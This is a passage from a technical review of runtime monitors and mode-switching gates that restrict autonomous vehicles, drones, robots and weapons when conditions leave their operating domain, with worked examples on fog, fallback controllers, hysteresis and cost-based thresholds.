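The labels are more lenient than the definition. If one continuation in a thousand ends in a crash, the window is outside the domain, but it is labelled safe if the simulation happens to end well. The learned monitor therefore approximates what usually happens next, and it learns only from the kinds of scene that the simulator produces. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, by Torfah, Junges and colleagues, presents VerifAI, an open-source toolkit that the original method uses to generate training and test runs. Cluitmans generated them using only Scenic, a programming language for describing driving scenes.

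Cluitmans's test involved a moving car and a parked one. The monitor received the distance from each front corner of the moving car to the parked car, the two closing speeds and the steering angle. It used the last five steps to predict a collision ten steps (one second) ahead. An alarm made the car brake. Each of the 50 learning cycles added 2,000 simulated runs.

In the easiest scenario, the cars collided if and only if they were in the same lane, and the monitor's inputs included whether they were. It learned a decision tree with a single question, and no collisions occurred. In the second scenario, the cars started in random lanes and the monitor no longer received lane information. The share of runs with a collision fell to almost zero after about 20 cycles. In every remaining collision, the monitor raised the alarm less than a second beforehand.

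The third scenario was harder because the car had to steer out of a parking space behind the parked car. Collisions stayed rare, but in some later cycles the monitor raised an alarm in nearly every run. A gate with this monitor would be safe mainly because it would rarely let the car leave. Cluitmans considers the monitor better overall near the start of training, when both rates were fairly low, and suggests that it later overfitted to the collisions in its data.

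Cluitmans chose decision trees partly because people can read them, but the final tree in the second scenario had 213 nodes, too many to print legibly in the thesis. An engineer could follow one path through such a tree to find out why the monitor stopped the car, but could not easily check the whole domain the tree describes.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection compares a new input with a model's training data. It can catch a condition that the domain's definition leaves out, if that condition makes the input look unusual.

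The air-taxi team measured four simple properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of sharp edges. They fitted a curve to each property's values in the training images, and an image counts as unfamiliar if any of its values falls in the rare extremes. Checking each property separately misses unusual combinations, such as a dark image with many edges when the training images were dark or had many edges but not both. The team therefore also used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the training average and accounts for properties that normally rise and fall together.

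To test the idea, they put three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens on the last flight. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the edge score stayed at or below 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the comparison images from inside the domain. A threshold between those values would have caught every blurred image. The result comes from one severe fault on one flight, and a lens with a thin film of dirt would be harder to distinguish from a clean one.

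Other detectors check values computed inside the model. A neural network turns an image into lists of numbers, called features, before it gives an answer. Engineers can record the features that accompany correct answers and define boxes around them, each with a minimum and maximum for every number. If a new image's features fall outside every box, the monitor rejects the model's answer.

*ALOOD* (2026) uses language to help detect unfamiliar objects in lidar data. It relies on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same numerical form. However, a vehicle can meet an unfamiliar object without leaving its domain. For example, a car designed for city streets may meet a parade float there that is absent from its training data.

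### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three questions that researchers often mix up:

- **Domain monitoring** asks whether the operating conditions are within the written limits.
- **Out-of-distribution monitoring** asks whether the input is unlike the training data.
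- **Out-of-model-scope monitoring** asks whether the model's internal values or output suggest that its answer is wrong.

The first two groups can run before the model does, while the third can run only after the model has processed the input. Many researchers also use the term "out-of-distribution" for detectors that rely on the model's internal features. Dario and colleagues put these detectors in the third group because an unusual feature may come from an unusual image or from a model that has processed an ordinary one incorrectly.

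They tested all three on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The written domain requires the aircraft to be within a cone-shaped approach path, with one fully visible runway, in clear daylight and good weather. Only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic training images were inside that cone, and they discarded the rest before training.

The domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone. The out-of-distribution monitor used the same four image properties that the air-taxi team used. The model-scope monitor drew boxes around the internal features of correct detections. The model made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images of runways it had never seen. All figures in the table are percentages of the whole test set.

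| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, with little overlap between them, but they also rejected almost two-fifths of the correct results. Dario and colleagues conclude that this availability is too low for safety-critical use.

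The first two monitors caught few more errors than random rejection would have. The domain monitor rejected 20.5% of the images and caught errors in 4.6% of the test set. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors in about 4.1%, so being outside the approach cone barely predicted whether the model would find the runway on these images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught errors in 4.1% of the test set, against 3.9% by chance. Only the model-scope monitor did much better than chance, with 4.0% against 2.1%.

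A domain monitor can still be useful in such a case. It enforces the limits within which engineers have evidence that the system works, and a model that happens to succeed outside them may not do so again. In the air-taxi test, leaving the domain did coincide with a steep fall in performance. A domain monitor predicts errors better when its limits describe conditions that impair the model.

The second experiment added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the images. The domain monitor could not detect any of these changes because it received only the aircraft's position and attitude. Fog was outside the written domain, but the monitor would count any aircraft on the correct approach as "inside", even in thick fog.

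| Added effect | Model errors | Caught by out-of-distribution monitor | Caught by model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 8.0 |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Strongest noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 4.7 |

The out-of-distribution monitor caught nearly all the errors in strong fog, but only by rejecting about 95% of the images, including many the model had processed correctly. With the strongest noise, it rejected every image. It accepted most images with medium frosted-glass blur, perhaps because the blur changes the four image properties too little. The model-scope monitor, the best of the three on ordinary images, missed most errors on the damaged ones. Dario and colleagues suggest filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and using the model-scope monitor only on the rest.

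### Naming conditions with a vision-language model

All these monitors need an instrument or a specially trained component for each kind of condition. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text, could replace many of them. Engineers would give it a camera image and a list of conditions and ask which are present. They would add a condition by editing the list.

*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that had not been trained for the task. The test covered 232 conditions, most of them from ISO's taxonomy, in five groups: road markings, scenery, signs, weather and "trigger conditions", such as a sign that is hard to read. The team collected ten images for each condition, mainly daytime scenes that showed it clearly.

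Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. With all 232 conditions in one list, GPT-4o named the right one for 40% of the images. Splitting the list into five requests, each addressed to an imaginary specialist, raised the figure to 59%. Adding step-by-step instructions for examining the image raised it to 73%. Asking the model to identify the type of street first and then choose among conditions that fit it lowered the figure to 22%, because a mistake about the street carried over into the second answer.

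They then gave the best prompt to four models. The table shows recall, the share of images for which the model named the labelled condition.

| Group of conditions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road markings | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Scenery | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Signs | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Trigger conditions | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
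| Weather | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| All 232 conditions | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick did worst on road markings, Gemini on weather and Molmo on trigger conditions. Maverick had particular trouble with rare markings and local road damage, and Molmo with lane counts, damage and bad weather. The weather scores are based on only 120 images, so small gaps between them mean little. GPT-4o and Gemini, for example, differ by about four images.

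The scores may overstate how well the models perform. The researchers chose the prompt on the same images they used for the comparison, and a camera on a wet night would produce less clear pictures. The test also could not count false alarms, because each image has only one label. A second test, on a street-image collection with fewer and more common categories, did count them. Gemini found 98% of the labelled items, but 29% of the items it reported were wrong. GPT-4o found 92%, and 18% of the items it reported were wrong. In a gate, such false reports would cause needless restrictions.

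Ünal and colleagues judge a recall of 0.73 too low for a model that alone decides whether a car may drive. They recommend using such models under human oversight, for example to check a planned route in advance. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the study does not show how well the best current models would do. Better recognition would not solve the problem of cost and speed, because the best prompt uses more than 24,000 tokens (units of text) and submits each image five times.

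### Warning before the exit

A monitor that reports an exit at the moment it happens is often too late. The fallback needs time, whether it is a driver who has to look up and take the wheel or a manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop. The warning has to come early enough to cover that time as well as the monitor's own delay:

*t*(exit) − *t*(condition becomes detectable) ≥ *t*(monitor) + *t*(fallback)

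*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), a study of Level 4 vehicle design, describes monitors that detect an approaching limit and reduce what the vehicle does before its normal performance becomes unsafe. The simplest way is to add a warning bound inside the real one, as in the drone's altitude rules. Torens and colleagues recommend several such bounds, so that a pilot has time to understand the situation. But they note that ASTM's standard for switching between a complex function and a backup gives only general guidance on where to put them.

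The time a fixed margin allows depends on how fast the system is approaching its limit. The drone's upper warning comes at 45 metres and its limit is 50, so the pilot has five seconds to react at a climb rate of 1 m/s but only one second at 5 m/s. If the pilot needs three seconds, the margin is enough only for climbs slower than about 1.7 m/s. A better rule is to divide the remaining distance by the climb rate and warn the pilot when the result drops to three seconds. This works as long as the climb rate stays roughly constant.

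How much warning a car gets depends on where its information comes from. Suppose a driver needs ten seconds to take over. At 60 km/h, the car covers 167 metres in that time. A map can show the end of an approved motorway several kilometres ahead. A camera that first detects a fog bank at 100 metres gives only six seconds, so the system would have to slow down, receive a report from a weather service or another vehicle, or use a fallback that needs no driver. If the monitor were a vision-language model that took two seconds to reply, the car would travel another 33 metres before the warning.

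Learned monitors include the warning time in their definition as the horizon *d*, which should be at least as long as the fallback takes. In Cluitmans's simulations it was one second, which was enough for the car to brake in the second scenario but would be far too short for a handover to a person. Any situation that stays safe through every possible 20 steps also stays safe through the first 10, but one that stays safe through 10 may become unsafe later. A longer horizon can therefore only shrink the domain, and the system will stop or slow down in more situations that would have turned out well.

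A system sometimes leaves its domain without usable warning. Deep water just beyond a bend may come into view only when the car is a second or two away, and a sensor failure can remove a measurement instantly. Prediction cannot help in these cases, so the fallback has to work after the system has left the domain.

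## How does a classified state switch the system between full, restricted and disabled modes?

If a gate only looks up the permitted actions for each class of environment, the same class always gets the same permissions. Most practical gates also need some memory. Whether a car should speed up again when fog thins depends on how long the air has been clear, and a car that loses a sensor reading needs to respond differently when it is moving than when it is parked.

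Engineers describe a gate with memory as a state machine. It consists of a list of modes, the actions that each mode permits and the conditions for moving between modes. The next mode depends on the present mode *m*, the classified state of the environment *c* and the time τ for which that state has lasted:

*m*(next) = δ(*m*, *c*, τ)

The system may then choose only from *A*(*m*), the actions permitted in its mode. Two cars in identical fog can therefore have different permissions if only one has just driven out of thicker fog.

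### A gate for a car in fog

A car should be able to stop within the distance it can see. Czarnecki's University of Waterloo lecture slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, list this among the basic requirements for safe driving behaviour. Sensor range, crests and curves all limit how far the car can see.

Suppose the car needs 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². At a speed of *v* metres per second, it travels 0.5*v* before it starts braking and *v*²/(2 × 4) while it brakes. With usable visibility *d*, the highest safe speed solves

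*d* = 0.5*v* + *v*²/8, which gives *v* = √(4 + 8*d*) − 2.

At 60 metres of visibility the speed limit is 20 m/s (72 km/h), and at 24 metres it is 12 m/s (43 km/h). A designer could base three modes on these two points.

| Mode | What the car may do | When it loses permissions | When it regains permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Drive at up to 20 m/s, with all manoeuvres | One reading below 60 m: restricted. One below 24 m: disabled | – |
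| Restricted | Drive at up to 12 m/s, without overtaking | One reading below 24 m: disabled | Readings above 75 m for 30 s: full |
| Disabled | Nothing; a fallback stops the car | – | Car stationary and readings above 30 m for 30 s: restricted |

The thresholds of 60 and 24 metres come from the formula. The thresholds for regaining permissions, each a quarter higher, and the 30-second wait are design choices for this example. The system cannot switch directly from disabled to full mode, so a car that has stopped in fog must drive slowly before it can return to full mode.

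Fixed modes give up some speed that the formula would allow. At 59 metres the car could safely drive at 19.8 m/s, but restricted mode holds it to 12 m/s. A gate could instead recalculate the limit continuously, like the rain monitor that Yu and colleagues built. But modes can prohibit whole manoeuvres as well as limit speed, and a developer can test three sets of permissions more thoroughly than a continuous range.

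### When the state is unknown

A parked car with no valid reading should stay disabled. *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, includes a guard like this, which activates the AI component only within predefined conditions.

Disabling the AI in a moving car triggers a stopping manoeuvre, which has its own dangers, so a half-second sensor dropout should not disable it. One solution is to gradually lower the last valid visibility reading until a new one arrives. Suppose that reading was 90 metres, and the designers assume that visibility never falls by more than 5 metres per second. After 6 seconds without a new reading, visibility could be as low as 60 metres, so the gate switches to restricted mode. After about 13 seconds, it could be as low as 24 metres, so the gate disables the AI. The rule still treats a missing value as outside the domain,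 but only once the last reading no longer guarantees enough visibility. That guarantee fails if visibility falls faster than assumed, as it could in a dense fog bank.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

In disabled mode, something other than the AI has to control the vehicle. A common arrangement, the Simplex architecture, combines a complex controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simple one that performs less well but that they can fully verify. A decision module watches the system and gives control to the simple controller when the complex one might lead to danger. Engineers also call this runtime assurance, because the evidence of safety comes partly from a check during operation.

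The decision module must act before the system becomes unsafe. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 45 metres ahead has not yet hit anything, but braking at 4 m/s² takes 50 metres, so the simple controller can no longer prevent the crash. Engineers therefore use the set *R* of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. If detection and switching together take *T* seconds, the complex controller may continue only while every state the system could reach within *T* seconds is in *R*.

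With *T* = 0.5 seconds, a car at 20 m/s covers 10 metres before the simple controller brakes, so the decision module has to act at 60 metres. This is the visibility formula again. Its first term is the distance lost to switching, and its second is the distance the fallback needs. Changing either one changes how fast the car may drive in normal operation:

| Switching delay | Fallback's braking | Speed limit at 60 m visibility |
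|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 20 m/s |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 18.3 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 14.5 m/s |

A weak fallback therefore narrows the conditions that allow full mode, even on trips where the fallback isn't needed. Better driving by the AI would not raise any of these limits unless the car could also detect obstacles from farther away.

The architecture also depends on visibility changing gradually. If it drops from 80 to 20 metres between two readings, a car at 20 m/s is already outside *R* before the monitor can detect the change. The fallback can still brake, which lowers the speed of any collision, but it cannot guarantee a stop within the visible distance.

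*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) lists what a Simplex-style wrapper needs to add safety to an AI system. The monitor must cover the relevant failures, the switch must be fast enough, and the fallback controller must be capable. Engineers must also show that the AI and the fallback will not fail together. If both rely on the same camera, for example, a dirty lens can disable them both at once.

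Czarnecki addresses common failures with two monitors and two separate channels. The primary channel contains the high-performance driving function, and the secondary channel contains a minimal fallback. In the University of Waterloo's research car, the secondary channel uses no machine learning and finds static obstacles with a lidar occupancy grid, a map of the small areas around the car that contain something solid enough to reflect laser light. The slides mention a "plastic bag" problem with this approach. The grid records only whether an area is occupied, so it cannot distinguish a drifting bag from a rock, and a fallback that relies on it may brake for harmless objects.

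Spotorno and colleagues also propose a way to detect that a system has entered unknown conditions. Their design, HYDRA, holds a library of models of how the machine behaves, each valid in a stated set of conditions, such as a dry or slippery road. While the car drives, a monitor compares each model's predictions with the measurements. If no model fits, the monitor rejects them all and the wrapper can switch to the fallback. A mismatch alone doesn't identify the cause, since a failing sensor can produce the same mismatch as an icy road. The paper describes the architecture and the tests that could refute it, but leaves the experiments to later work.

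### Shrinking the domain after a fault

Simplex replaces one controller with another. An alternative is to keep the main controller running and reduce the conditions in which it may drive. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) introduced this idea as the restricted operational domain, the part of the ODD that the vehicle can still handle with its remaining capabilities. If *k* is the set of working capabilities, the restricted domain is a subset *D*(*k*) of the ODD that shrinks as *k* does.

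One of their examples is a sensor failure that shortens the vehicle's detection range. In the visibility formula, a fault that cuts the range from 60 to 24 metres has the same effect as fog. The car may then drive no faster than 12 m/s, even on a clear day, because *d* is the car's detection range.

The right response to a fault also depends on where the car is. If the only camera that can read traffic lights fails, the restricted domain excludes junctions with lights but still includes motorways. A car on a motorway could continue to a suitable exit, while one approaching a city junction with lights would have to stop. A fixed rule such as "stop after any camera failure" would stop the car in both cases. Colwell's stated aim in the thesis *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* is to keep as much functionality as possible after a failure.

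*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020), a survey of how automated vehicles represent their own abilities, describes the architecture. A supervision layer runs alongside the driving functions:

1. Health monitors check the vehicle's components and report faults.
2. A manager converts these reports into restrictions on the ODD.
3. A monitor checks whether the vehicle is operating within the restricted domain.
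4. A supervisor selects the operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

Colwell built a proof of concept and concluded that the approach was viable and had brought Waterloo's research vehicle closer to Level 4. This is evidence that engineers can build such a system. To find out whether it makes driving safer, they would have to compare it with a simpler response to the same faults, such as always stopping.

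The approach is demanding because the health monitors have to detect a fault before it matters, and someone has to work out in advance how each loss of capability changes the domain. Ten components that can each work or fail have 1,024 possible combinations. Engineers can group many of these, but two minor faults may together remove an ability that neither removes alone.

Colwell and colleagues say the purpose of monitoring is to determine whether the vehicle is in a situation it was designed to handle safely, but Shakeri objects that they never define "situation". As with the full ODD, a machine can exclude a condition only if the domain has an attribute for it.

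Another difficulty is passing restrictions from the supervision layer to the driving software. According to the 2020 survey, Colwell and colleagues left the use of monitoring results inside the driving algorithms to future work. A route planner that does not receive a restriction may keep proposing junctions that the vehicle can no longer handle, and the supervisor then has to block each attempt. If the planner receives the restricted domain, it can choose another route, though the supervisor would still need to check that route in case the planner made a mistake.

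### Later work on degraded operation

A later paper, *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, distinguishes three policies for a vehicle after a fault: continue normally, continue with reduced abilities, or perform only a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. After a main computer fails, driving slowly to a depot requires more working sensors and computing power than stopping at the roadside, so designers have to choose the policy before they decide which components to duplicate.

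The same study checks sensing by direction as well as overall. A car that has lost its left-hand radar cannot safely move into the left lane, even though it may still detect most of its surroundings and an average over all its sensors could look acceptable. A gate should prohibit that manoeuvre, and a lower speed limit would be a poor substitute. The study demonstrates its method on an invented vehicle with illustrative numbers, so it offers a way to reason about degraded modes but does not measure their safety.

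*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) derives the full ODD of a remotely driven vehicle from what the vehicle can do in its degraded mode, whereas Colwell and colleagues start with the full ODD and shrink it when something fails. If a vehicle can only brake in its lane when the connection drops, its domain should contain only roads where stopping in the lane is acceptable. This excludes some roads that the vehicle could handle while connected, but a sudden loss of connection does not leave it somewhere its fallback is unsafe. A domain that shrinks after the fault may shrink too late to prevent this.

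*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent one of five "gears", which act as permission levels. A separate set of four states governs how much autonomy the whole group has. In 10,000 simulated runs of an assembly cell with three robot arms, with fault sizes based on measurements of real arms, the system detected 99.6% of anomalies, against 2.1% for a single-agent version. That baseline is easy to beat because it misses nearly every anomaly, and the detection rate does not show how much harm the gear changes prevented. Ramaswamy and Wang also prove that the arms never collide if the proof's assumptions hold.

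### Why regaining a permission should be harder than losing it

A gate with a single threshold can switch back and forth between modes when conditions hover around that threshold. In the fog example, each switch makes the car brake from 72 to 43 km/h or accelerate again, which is uncomfortable for passengers and confuses the drivers behind. CSIRO warns that the performance of a real-time system may suffer if its operator keeps switching the AI component on and off.

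Hysteresis prevents most of this flickering by using a stricter threshold to restore a permission than to withdraw it. A household thermostat works the same way when it turns the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. The table shows three gates during the same 100 seconds of fog, with a new visibility reading every 10 seconds. All three leave full mode when a reading falls below 60 metres.

| Time | Visibility | Restore at 60 m | Restore above 75 m | Restore after 30 s above 75 m |
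|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 66 m | Full | Full | Full |
| 10 s | 58 m | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| 20 s | 62 m | Full | Restricted | Restricted |
| 30 s | 59 m | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| 40 s | 64 m | Full | Restricted | Restricted |
| 50 s | 78 m | Full | Full | Restricted |
| 60 s | 72 m | Full | Full | Restricted |
| 70 s | 79 m | Full | Full | Restricted |
| 80 s | 81 m | Full | Full | Restricted |
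| 90 s | 77 m | Full | Full | Restricted |
| 100 s | 80 m | Full | Full | Full |

The first gate switches four times in 30 seconds. The other two switch only twice in the whole period. In the last column, the reading of 72 metres at 60 seconds resets the timer, so the 30-second count starts again at 70 seconds.

Making the gate more stable slows the journey. If the readings are accurate and each holds until the next, visibility was below 60 metres for only 20 seconds, but the third gate restricted the car for 90. During the extra 70 seconds, the car travelled 8 m/s below its full speed and fell 560 metres behind, or 28 seconds of travel. The extra wait had no benefit in this run because visibility stayed above 60 metres after the first reading of 78. It would have helped if that reading had come from a brief gap in the fog.

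Control engineers also limit switching because two controllers that each keep a machine stable can make it unstable if they alternate too quickly. A standard remedy is to require a minimum average time between switches. Spotorno and colleagues caution that engineers have to analyse the stability of each mode to derive this minimum, because limits on how sharply each model's output responds to its inputs are not enough on their own.

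### Recovery under attack

Unlike fog, an enemy can respond to the gate's thresholds. Oktenli (2026), in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, considers a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its data link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its sensors, so its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. If the software restores permission as readily as it withdraws it, one clean position update or a brief return of the link is enough to let the weapon attack again. An enemy who is jamming the weapon can then influence when it regains permission by choosing when to interrupt the jamming.

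Oktenli's rule is that permissions should contract at once and return only on sustained evidence. The essay calls the repeated movement between higher and lower permissions "permission flapping" and applies hysteresis to it, but the proposal goes further than a second threshold. It has four parts:

1. **Evidence for each action.** Developers state what must be true before the weapon may navigate, track a target, recommend an attack or carry one out. The conditions may include working sensors, reliable navigation, a confirmed target and distance from protected sites.
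2. **Separate rules for loss and recovery.** A failed mandatory condition takes effect immediately. Recovery requires evidence that lasts, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator or a combination of these.
3. **Permission tied to its evidence.** If the target track, navigation solution or software version changes before the weapon acts, the earlier permission lapses.
4. **Attacks on the recovery rule in testing.** Testers plot the weapon's permissions over time while they jam and deceive it, and check whether short pulses of interference can make it regain permission too early.

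The third part deals with target switching, which a timer cannot prevent. A weapon might observe one vehicle for 30 seconds, regain permission to attack, and then switch its track to a nearby vehicle that the evidence did not cover.

Oktenli does not propose one waiting time for all weapons, since a short-range system defending against a mass attack may have only seconds to act, while a munition near civilians can wait. He argues from how such weapons work and reports no trials. Withdrawing a permission after one bad reading also has a drawback, as the fog example shows, because a noisy sensor will trigger withdrawals often. HYDRA's monitor, by contrast, checks how long a mismatch has lasted before treating it as a change in conditions. Whether to wait for repeated readings depends on how often the classifier errs and how much harm can occur during the wait.

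### What the US directive on autonomous weapons requires

American policy already contains part of this rule. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons complete engagements within a time limit, a geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints, in line with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

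In state-machine terms, the clause defines two exits from full mode, one that disables the attack and one that makes it conditional on a person. It has no rule for regaining permission without that person, which is the gap Oktenli wants to close. It also doesn't specify how a weapon should detect that it has left its constraints. A commander can draw a geographic boundary on a map, but "other relevant environmental constraints" must be translated into measurable attributes, as a car's ODD must be.

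Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, compared the revised directive with the 2012 original. The original limited engagements only in time, while the revision added geographic limits and allowed for other constraints. The revision also replaced a duty to "ensure" these properties with a duty to provide sufficient confidence in them, which Scharre considers a softer requirement.

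The directive also generally requires a new senior review, before development and again before fielding, if developers modify an approved autonomous weapon so that its intended operating environment or the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially. Some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt from this review. Oktenli adds that a newer testing manual, DoD Manual 5000.101, calls for tests under electronic attack and in degraded states, but neither document makes the weapon's permissions over time a standard measurement.

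These rules may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days in June 2026. In late September, after the deadline, the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported that the Pentagon had not yet published a new version (*미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’*).

A written requirement also does not guarantee that anyone monitors a weapon in service. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them at an early stage. Three of the ten officials did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

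### Could an enemy switch the system off?

If a gate withdraws permissions when sensing degrades, an enemy has a reason to interfere with the sensors. Continuous jamming could create an area where autonomous weapons are not permitted to attack. Oktenli replies that the enemy is attacking the sensors anyway, and that leaving permissions unchanged does not restore the lost information. A weapon with full permissions and corrupted sensor data can still attack, but it is less likely to hit the right target.

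Oktenli thinks it is better to design a useful restricted mode in advance. A weapon that may no longer attack could still navigate, observe, follow a target, relay data or return to a designated area. Alternatively, the mode might allow attacks on some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, and require outside confirmation for others. Each permission should depend only on the evidence it needs, so that losing satellite navigation does not stop the weapon from recording what its camera detects.

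This reduces what the enemy gains but does not remove it. If the enemy wanted only to prevent an attack, it has succeeded once the weapon is limited to circling and observing. A slow recovery rule can also reduce the amount of jamming needed. If recovery takes 30 seconds of clean evidence, a one-second burst every 30 seconds keeps the weapon restricted indefinitely, although the jammer transmits only about 3% of the time. With immediate recovery, the same bursts would leave the weapon fully permitted for most of each cycle, including moments when its information about the target was wrong.

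Confirmation from an independent source could shorten the wait if the jamming does not affect that source too. An operator could also restore permission if the link to the system still works. The usefulness of a restricted mode depends on the mission. A reconnaissance drone that keeps its camera and navigation can do most of its job, but a system built to intercept incoming missiles cannot protect anyone while it is only allowed to track them.

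## When should the system restrict itself, given that its classifier errs?

The fog gate described earlier switches modes at 60 and 24 metres of visibility, which works only if the readings are accurate. A classifier gives at best a probability, such as an 8% chance that the street ahead is flooded. The developer has to decide how high that probability may rise before the car loses permissions, and that threshold depends mainly on how bad each kind of error is.

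### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that the present state is unsafe for full operation, *C*ₙ the cost of a needless restriction and *C*ₘ the cost of a missed one. If the gate restricts the system, it makes an error only when the state is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*ₙ. If it leaves the system in full mode, the expected cost is *pC*ₘ. Restricting is cheaper when *pC*ₘ > (1 − *p*)*C*ₙ, which rearranges to

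*p* > *C*ₙ / (*C*ₙ + *C*ₘ).

If a missed restriction is 100 times as bad as a needless one, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The car should therefore restrict itself at an 8% flood risk, even though the street is probably passable. Elkan (2001) derives the general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and notes that it can likewise be rational for a bank to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

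The rule's most important assumption is that restriction removes the danger. If restricting the car still leaves a cost *R* in the unsafe state, the threshold becomes *C*ₙ / (*C*ₙ + *C*ₘ − *R*). With costs of 1 and 100, a restriction that prevents only half the harm (*R* = 50) should begin at about 2% instead of 1%. If *R* is 100, the restriction achieves nothing and the gate should never impose it. Stopping or slowing can also cause new harm, which raises the threshold further.

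All costs must also be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises the cost table of a loan dataset that assigns a cost of 1 to turning down a good customer and 0 to turning down a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. A gate's developer can easily make the same mistake. Cancelling a taxi ride loses the fare whether or not the street is flooded. If the fare is worth 1 and the flood damage 5, the correct threshold is 1/5, but a developer who counts the lost fare only when the street is dry will get 1/6.

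The probability has to be calibrated, meaning that about 8% of the moments the classifier rates at 8% risk are unsafe. The rule also treats each decision separately, so it ignores the drawbacks of frequent switching, which hysteresis reduces.

### Thresholds for three modes

With three modes, the gate compares three expected losses. In this invented example, driving slowly incurs a loss of 1 from the delay, plus an expected harm of 20 if the state is unsafe. Stopping incurs a loss of 11 in either state.

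| Mode | Cost if the state is safe | Cost if the state is unsafe | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 100 | 100*p* |
| Restricted | 1 | 21 | 1 + 20*p* |
| Disabled | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Full mode has the lowest expected loss while *p* is below 1.25%, restricted mode between 1.25% and 50%, and disabled mode above 50%. The middle band is wide because slow driving adds little loss of its own and prevents most of the harm. If it prevented less than about 9% of the harm, restricted mode would never have the lowest expected loss, and the gate should go straight from full to disabled.

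*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the same method to robots that take instructions from people. The robot can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. Asking has a penalty of 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should act when the probability that the instruction is unsafe is below 1/19 (5.3%), refuse when it is above 60% and otherwise ask. Raising the penalty for an unsafe action from 20 to 100 lowers the first threshold to 1/99 and leaves the second unchanged, so the robot asks more often but does not refuse more often.

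Derner's tests also show how much the gate's decisions depend on the estimated probability. Language models classified each instruction ten times, and on the calibration data all ten answers agreed for 74% to 98% of instructions, depending on the model and its settings. Developers then have to estimate how likely a unanimous answer is to be wrong. In two of six set-ups this estimate was slightly too high, and a gate that relied on the votes alone never carried out a clear instruction.

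CATWAY avoids this by combining the votes with the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. It carried out none of 142 unsafe test instructions. On household tasks it also carried out only 72% of the clear ones, against 92% for a model that Derner simply prompted to choose. By the cost table, the trade was worth making:

| Method, household tasks | Average cost per instruction |
|---|---|
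| CATWAY | 0.28 |
| Model given the cost table in its prompt | 0.57 |
| Model simply prompted to choose | 0.83 |

CATWAY had the advantage of 432 labelled household instructions, which the prompted models never received. On other robots and tasks, its lead over the prompt with the cost table was statistically significant in only 4 of 12 comparisons.

### Rare dangers and frequent false alarms

Suppose 1 minute in 1,000 is unsafe, and a classifier raises an alarm in 99% of unsafe minutes and 1% of safe ones. Over 100,000 minutes, it raises 99 alarms in the 100 unsafe minutes and 999 in the 99,900 safe ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are warranted.

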